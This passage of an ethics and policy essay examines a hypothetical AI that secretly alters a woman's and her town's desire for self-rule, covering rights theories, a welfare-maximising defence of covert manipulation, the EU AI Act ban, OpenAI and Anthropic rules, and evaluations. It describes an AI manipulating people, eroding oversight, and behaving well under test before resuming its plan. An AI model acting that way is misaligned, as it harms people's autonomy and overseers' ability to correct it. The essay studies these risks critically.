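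| Method | Right over her body | Right against mental interference (Douglas) | Right to form attitudes in the light of reasons (Ratoff) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | No | No | No |
| Selection | No | Perhaps, if the timing did the work | Yes, if the timing did the work |
| Habituation | No | Probably, if it works by conditioning | Probably |
| Direct alteration | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disclosed programme | No | No, if she waived it | No, if she waived it |

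Infringements also differ in size. In a short article about his book, Douglas suggests that how serious the wrong is may depend on how important the altered mental state was. A state can be important because many other mental states depend on it, or because the person identifies with it. Ruth's desire for self-rule was important in both ways, since it shaped how she reacted to her brother and the council, and she was rather proud of it. Lifting her mood for a week would have interfered with her much less.

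Douglas isn't sure whether further effects make an interference bigger. For example, a drug might cure someone's gloom, and he might then develop a passion for model trains. If the passion adds to the interference, the AI is also responsible for Ruth's lost interest in council meetings.

### What if manipulation isn't usually bad?

Shlomo Cohen, who compares manipulation to operating a mechanism, denies that it is even typically bad. According to the encyclopedia's summary of his 2025 book, the resemblance is stronger when the influencer gets into someone's head, exploits her weaknesses, hides what he is doing or produces an effect she doesn't want, but manipulation requires none of these. Extreme cases have given manipulation its bad reputation, but people also manipulate each other to get through awkward moments, as when a host soothes a nervous guest's insecurities to help him join a conversation.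 Cohen thinks human relations depend too heavily on such influence for manipulation to be inherently bad.

One objection to Cohen's neutral use of "manipulative" is that people who call an influence manipulative are usually criticising it. The neutral use may still be useful for other purposes.

If we accept Cohen's view, calling the AI manipulative doesn't count against it, but the features that make it manipulative still might. The tablet has nearly all of them. The AI hid it from Ruth, it acted directly on her brain, and it had an effect she would have rejected at thirty-eight. The disclosed programme has far fewer of these features, and frank argument has hardly any. Because the features come in degrees, Cohen's view suits someone who thinks the AI did something slightly wrong in one version and seriously wrong in another. It doesn't do much to defend the AI's use of the tablet, because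 the host at the party did nothing comparable.

### The welfare maximiser's case

Suppose the AI did wrong Ruth pro tanto. Someone who thinks we should maximise welfare can accept this and say that the benefits outweigh the wrong. In the earlier calculation, Ruth gains 3 units from each decision once she no longer minds who makes it. If the AI makes 100 such decisions a year, she gains 300 units a year and 9,000 over thirty years. A town of 10,000 adults gains 90 million over the same period. If the wrong to each person has a fixed size, the benefits of enough decisions will outweigh it.

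The maximiser can add that somebody also loses if the AI holds back. Ruth will have a smaller pension and fewer free evenings, and being treated with respect would be small consolation. Most people would manipulate a friend out of a dangerous habit if nothing else worked. They already accept that welfare can justify manipulation, so the only disagreement seems to be about how much welfare is needed.

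### Replies that accept the assumptions

Even if the AI is right about everything, it has to show that it needed to manipulate people to get these benefits. The interrogator had no honest method that would work, but the AI could have announced a programme.

Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 adults would freely join an open programme and 1,000 would refuse. A secret programme would reach all 10,000. Secrecy would bring extra benefits only to the 1,000, because the others would have benefited anyway, but it would wrong everybody. If each person gains *G* and the wrong to each has the weight *W*, secrecy is worthwhile only if *G* is more than ten times *W*. If more people would refuse an open programme, *G* would not need to be as large, but the AI would then be justifying secrecy by the large number of people who would have said no.

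A stronger reply is that some rights should not be weighed against welfare. Douglas uses "right" to mean only a pro tanto duty owed to someone, but notes that other philosophers think rights are absolute or act as trumps. Ratoff quotes Robert Nozick's remark about individuals that "there are things no person or group may do to them". For example, a surgeon may not take a kidney from a sleeping patient, even if the recipient will gain far more than the patient loses.

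The maximiser will point out that the patient loses a kidney for someone else's sake, whereas Ruth gets the benefits herself. But this also means that the AI could have asked her. A right that she can waive is meant to let her decide whether to make the exchange. If the AI may make the exchange for her whenever it is good, the right protects her only from bad exchanges.

An absolute right against manipulation would have the awkward result that the interrogator may not manipulate the terrorist, unless the terrorist has forfeited that right. A more moderate view is that rights give way to prevent disasters but not to improve pensions. Its supporters have to say roughly where the threshold is, and they have to deny that many small benefits, such as free evenings for 10,000 people, can add up to reach it. That denial seems reasonable to many people, but a maximiser won't accept it.

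While the assumptions hold, the scale of the change matters less than one might expect, because the benefits and the number of people wronged grow in the same proportion. But changing a whole town leaves nobody to object on anyone else's behalf. If a man manipulates his sister into giving up her independence, her friends still value theirs and may say something. Once the AI has changed everyone in town, the children there may grow up without meeting anyone who cares who makes the decisions. Since nobody's welfare suffers, this is an objection only for those who think a community should remain able to question how it lives.

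### Replies that deny them

The AI in the test case is right about welfare by stipulation. A real AI and the people who built it could at most be confident that it was right. A rule that allowed AIs to manipulate people when the AIs knew best would in practice allow it whenever the AIs thought they knew best. This is a good reason not to give any actual AI such a rule, though it doesn't show that Ruth's AI acted wrongly.

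The possibility of error matters more here than with most benevolent manipulation, because the desire for self-rule helps people notice and correct errors. Ruth at forty-eight would still notice if her pension vanished, but she might miss a slower loss, such as friendships the AI let lapse because it underrated them. At thirty-eight, she would have asked why it had declined so many invitations for her.

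Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the AI has made a mistake that loses Ruth 3,000 units a year, ten times what she would otherwise gain. If someone notices after a year and she goes back to deciding for herself, the expected result over thirty years is 0.9 × 9,000 − 0.1 × 3,000, a gain of 7,800 units. If nobody notices for thirty years, it is 0.9 × 9,000 − 0.1 × 90,000, a loss of 900. The chance of a mistake is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from whether someone corrects it.

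An AI that took this seriously could leave people with some of their desire for self-rule. If Ruth minded half as much as she used to, its decisions would be worth 7.5 units to her, only half a unit more than her own. But if she minded enough to catch the mistake within a year, the expected gain would be 0.9 × 1,500 − 0.1 × 3,000, or 1,050 units, which is far less than the AI aimed for but better than losing 900.

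The town could try to keep the larger gain by having outside inspectors check the AI's work every year. The inspectors would need to come from a place where people still want to govern themselves, and be willing to ask unwelcome questions. This would stop working if every town used the same AI, because the inspectors would have lost that desire too. A mistake about what makes people's lives go well would also affect all the towns at once.

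## Would present rules for AI forbid it?

Suppose Ruth's town were in the European Union, where the law bans some manipulation by AI. The ban, Article 5(1)(a) of the *AI Act*, has applied since 2 February 2025, and a company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The first draft of the ban covered only subliminal techniques. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, amendments from the European Parliament led to the addition of manipulative and deceptive techniques.

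The main aid to reading the article is the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which date from February 2025. They are not binding, and the Commission's announcement, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), leaves the authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission divides the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

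1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These are meant to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take one they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

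The town uses the AI, so the first condition holds.

### Which techniques count?

The Commission calls a technique subliminal if the person is unaware of the influence, of how it works, or of its effects on her decisions or her "value- and opinion-formation". This definition is the part of the guidelines closest to Ruth's case. Most of the examples are images and sounds too brief or faint to notice, and none is a drug, but the migraine tablet affects her without her awareness in much the same way.

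Purposefully manipulative techniques aim to influence, alter or control behaviour in a way that undermines autonomy and free choice. They typically exploit biases, psychological vulnerabilities or "situational factors", which would surely include a pile of marking on a Sunday evening. The Commission gives a very similar example, in which a system secretly infers shoppers' emotions and offers them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy.

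This resembles Susser and colleagues' account of hidden influence, but the ban also covers techniques that people know about and can't resist, which might help someone like Zaire with her baby adverts. No human has to intend the manipulation, since a system may learn it in training. Here the ban is closer to the functional version of Klenk's account, and a company could not defend itself by arguing that machines have no intentions.

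The ban doesn't cover lawful persuasion. The Commission describes a persuasive system as one that explains its objectives, gives accurate information and helps people evaluate that information. The AI's arguments about Ruth's pension meet most of this description, but she doesn't know the AI's objective in making them. The disclosed programme fits the description better. The Commission thinks even subliminal techniques for learning a language are not manipulative if the system discloses them and learners freely consent.

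### Behaviour or values?

The third condition is about decisions, and losing interest in self-rule isn't a decision. While the law was still in draft, *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) proposed extending it to cover manipulation of preferences as well as behaviour. The final wording still refers to behaviour.

A regulator could avoid this problem by looking at what Ruth does once her values have changed. Say in the sixth year she lets the AI choose her doctor, which she would have refused at thirty-eight. The Commission holds that an informed decision requires knowing, among other things, how the AI may affect one's behaviour. Ruth doesn't know this, so her decision is not fully informed. On this reading, selection, habituation and direct alteration could all meet the third condition.

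The regulator would have to compare Ruth with someone the AI hadn't changed. EU consumer law, which the Commission recommends as a guide, uses an "average consumer" who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Because this is a legal standard and not a statistical average, the regulator could still use it after ten years, when the average resident of Ruth's town would also let the AI choose the doctor.

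### Does the AI escape because it does no harm?

The Commission understands significant harm as a significant adverse impact on people's physical or psychological health or on their financial and economic interests. Ruth almost certainly hasn't suffered such harm, since she has a bigger pension and more free time, and by stipulation her life is better overall.

The Commission discusses a benevolent manipulator, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. It concludes that the chatbot is unlikely to cause significant harm, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. It adds that the chatbot makes no hidden attempt to influence decisions beyond promoting healthy habits. Ruth's AI has a further hidden aim, but the ban would apply only if that aim were likely to cause someone significant harm.

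A critic might argue that losing the desire for self-rule is itself a significant harm, and parts of the guidelines support this. The Commission says the ban is meant to protect autonomy as well as well-being. It accepts that psychological harm can build up slowly without being apparent, and it treats effects as more serious when they last or reach many people. It also mentions wider harms to society, which could include a town losing interest in governing itself.

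But the third condition already requires impaired autonomy, so the fourth, significant harm, would add very little if impaired autonomy were enough to meet it. The Commission also says that harms to society may compound the other kinds of harm, and it wants the prohibitions read narrowly because they carry the highest fines. A court could disagree, but the critic would have the harder case to make.

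A real AI would be more likely than Ruth's to break the law, because the law also covers harm that is reasonably likely. In the earlier example, the AI had a one-in-ten chance of making a large mistake that nobody would notice. It isn't clear whether one in ten is "reasonably likely", but the Commission would consider whether the company could have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it.

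Other laws fill some of the gap. EU consumer law does not require significant harm, so it might apply if a company sold Ruth the service, though less obviously if her council provided it. Laws on medicines would presumably forbid the tablet whatever it did to her values. The neighbouring ban in Article 5(1)(b), on exploiting vulnerabilities, does not help, because it covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and it too requires significant harm.

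### The 2026 amendment

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, amended Article 5 but left point (a) unchanged. It added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

Neither new ban requires proof of significant harm. The ban on intimate images depends on whether the person has given free, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent. Lawmakers could write a similar rule for AI systems designed to change people's values. Four of the AI's five methods would then be illegal however much they improved Ruth's life, and the disclosed programme would need her explicit consent, which she could not give by leaving a box blank.

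The EU shows little sign of planning such a rule. In May 2026 the Commission published its first review of the prohibitions, the *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). Most member states at the relevant meeting saw no need for changes yet, partly because the rules for enforcing the prohibitions were not due to apply until 2 August 2026. But the Commission decided to keep monitoring addictive design and AI companions.

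The review's evidence included a database of 3,791 AI incidents, compiled mostly from news reports. Ruth would not appear in such a database, because nothing has happened to her that a newspaper would report. Complaints are unlikely to reveal her case either, because the residents have stopped minding, although anyone with grounds to suspect a violation, including people from outside the town, may complain to the authorities.

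### Why require harm at all?

The harm condition exempts a lot of influence that hardly anyone wants to ban. The Commission's examples include a music service that recommends songs to match people's inferred moods, and a security course that deliberately deceives employees for their own good by sending them fake phishing messages without warning. Without the condition, lawmakers would need to list exceptions for such cases, and companies would have to guess whether the exceptions covered them.

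Harm is also easier to establish than a loss of one's own values. A regulator can find evidence of harm in medical records and bank statements, but to show that Ruth's new attitude isn't hers, it would have to side with either Frankfurt or his critics, which is a poor basis for a fine of 7% of turnover.

The law allows an AI to manipulate people as long as the manipulation doesn't seriously harm them. A duty to disclose could narrow this gap without banning anything. The Act already requires chatbots to be designed so that people know they are talking to an AI. It could also require companies to tell people at the start if a system is meant to change what they value.

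### Developers' own rules

Some of OpenAI's rules for its models come closer to forbidding what happens to Ruth. In the 27 October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI commits not to let its models be used for manipulation, "for undermining human autonomy, or eroding participation in civic processes". OpenAI updated the document in December 2025 and August 2026, and its summaries of those updates in *Model Release Notes* mention no change to this commitment.

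The commitment can apply even when no one is harmed. It doesn't define manipulation, but its last two phrases describe results, so they could apply whatever method the AI used. Ruth once went to every meeting about the swimming pool. If the AI has made her and her neighbours lose interest in such meetings, it has arguably eroded their participation in civic processes, even if it announced the programme first. OpenAI could reply that participation isn't eroded when people knowingly choose to give it up.

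This commitment is about what people use the models for, but Ruth's AI might have adopted its aim by itself. A principle OpenAI added in September 2025 fits that situation better. It compares an AI agent to a consultant with an agreed scope of work, who may pursue only actions and subgoals that the user has explicitly or implicitly accepted. Ruth agreed that the AI should pay her bills, but she never agreed to the subgoal of making her stop minding who pays them. The principle is close to Greenspan's idea that a manipulator violates the terms of a relationship, and it counts against habituation even though each step is helpful.

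In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI also writes that its models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid "steering users with an agenda". This rule resembles the accounts based on hidden intentions, but it is stricter because it also covers open agendas. It would even apply to sound arguments if the AI picked them to change what Ruth cares about.

A section on real-world ties, added in October 2025, discourages behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Reliance usually develops over many conversations, so this rule does concern slow change. But Ruth relies on the AI for practical matters and is as fond of her brother as ever.

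The table compares the ban with OpenAI's rules. Article 5(1)(a) forbids none of the five methods because Ruth's AI is unlikely to harm anyone, so the middle column shows which ones the article would forbid if significant harm were likely.

| Method | Would the EU ban apply if harm were likely? | Does it break OpenAI's rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | Probably not, especially if the AI states its aim | Yes, if it steers her with an agenda |
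| Selection | Yes | Yes |
| Habituation | Probably | Yes, because she never agreed to the aim |
| Direct alteration | Probably | Yes |
| Disclosed programme | No, if she freely consents | Perhaps, if it erodes civic participation |

Anthropic rewrote its principles for Claude in January 2026 as a "constitution". Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* that the purpose is to teach the model how to think and not just what to do. This approach could suit a case like Ruth's, because a list of forbidden techniques would probably not mention free evenings, but a model with good judgement might still foresee their effect.

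But a model that relies on judgement also has to judge what manipulation is. If it thought people care too much about self-rule, it could use Noggle's 1996 account to conclude sincerely that it wasn't manipulating anybody. *The Code Is Not the Law* (Klaassen and Schroeder, 2026) raises a different worry, that Anthropic's talk of a constitution may obscure who has the power to shape the model's behaviour and who is accountable for it.

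Claude's training not to undermine human oversight might not protect Ruth either. Her town still has oversight if that only requires people to be able to correct the AI. But if people must actually check the AI and correct it, habituation weakens oversight every year.

Many developers also publish safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage risks as their models become more capable. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, and note that most such measures remain voluntary. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework deals with *harmful* manipulation, so it is hard to apply to Ruth's AI for the same reason as the EU ban.

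### Could a test detect the change?

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's test of how well its models follow the Model Spec. The test uses 596 short conversations covering 225 parts of the document, an average of fewer than three per part. The model being tested writes the next reply in each conversation, and another model grades that reply five times from 1 to 7. The reply passes if its median grade is 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the test doesn't weight conversations by importance or frequency.

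This test could catch a model that flatters or deceives someone in a single reply, but it would probably miss habituation. Suppose the AI offers to take over one more task each month for ten years, and each of the 120 offers lowers Ruth's desire for self-rule by less than 0.01 on the scale from 0 to 1. A grader who saw only one of them would see a polite offer to do the shopping. Selection is hard to detect too, since a grader who reads a story about relief can't tell which stories the AI left out. Guo and Wolfe list longer conversations among their next steps, but even those would be far shorter than ten years.

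Researchers would do better to measure the people, with the kind of long-term study described earlier and a comparison group that doesn't use the AI. If the desire for self-rule falls by 0.1 a year and answers have a standard deviation of 0.25, then by a common rule of thumb about 100 people in each group would be enough to detect the change after one year. Researchers would need more than 14,000 in each group to detect it after one month.

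A study like this would also help because, according to Bengio and colleagues, models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so an AI might behave well in the short conversations and resume its plan afterwards. The Commission gives such behaviour as an example of a deceptive technique, but Article 5(1)(a) would forbid it only if it were reasonably likely to cause significant harm.
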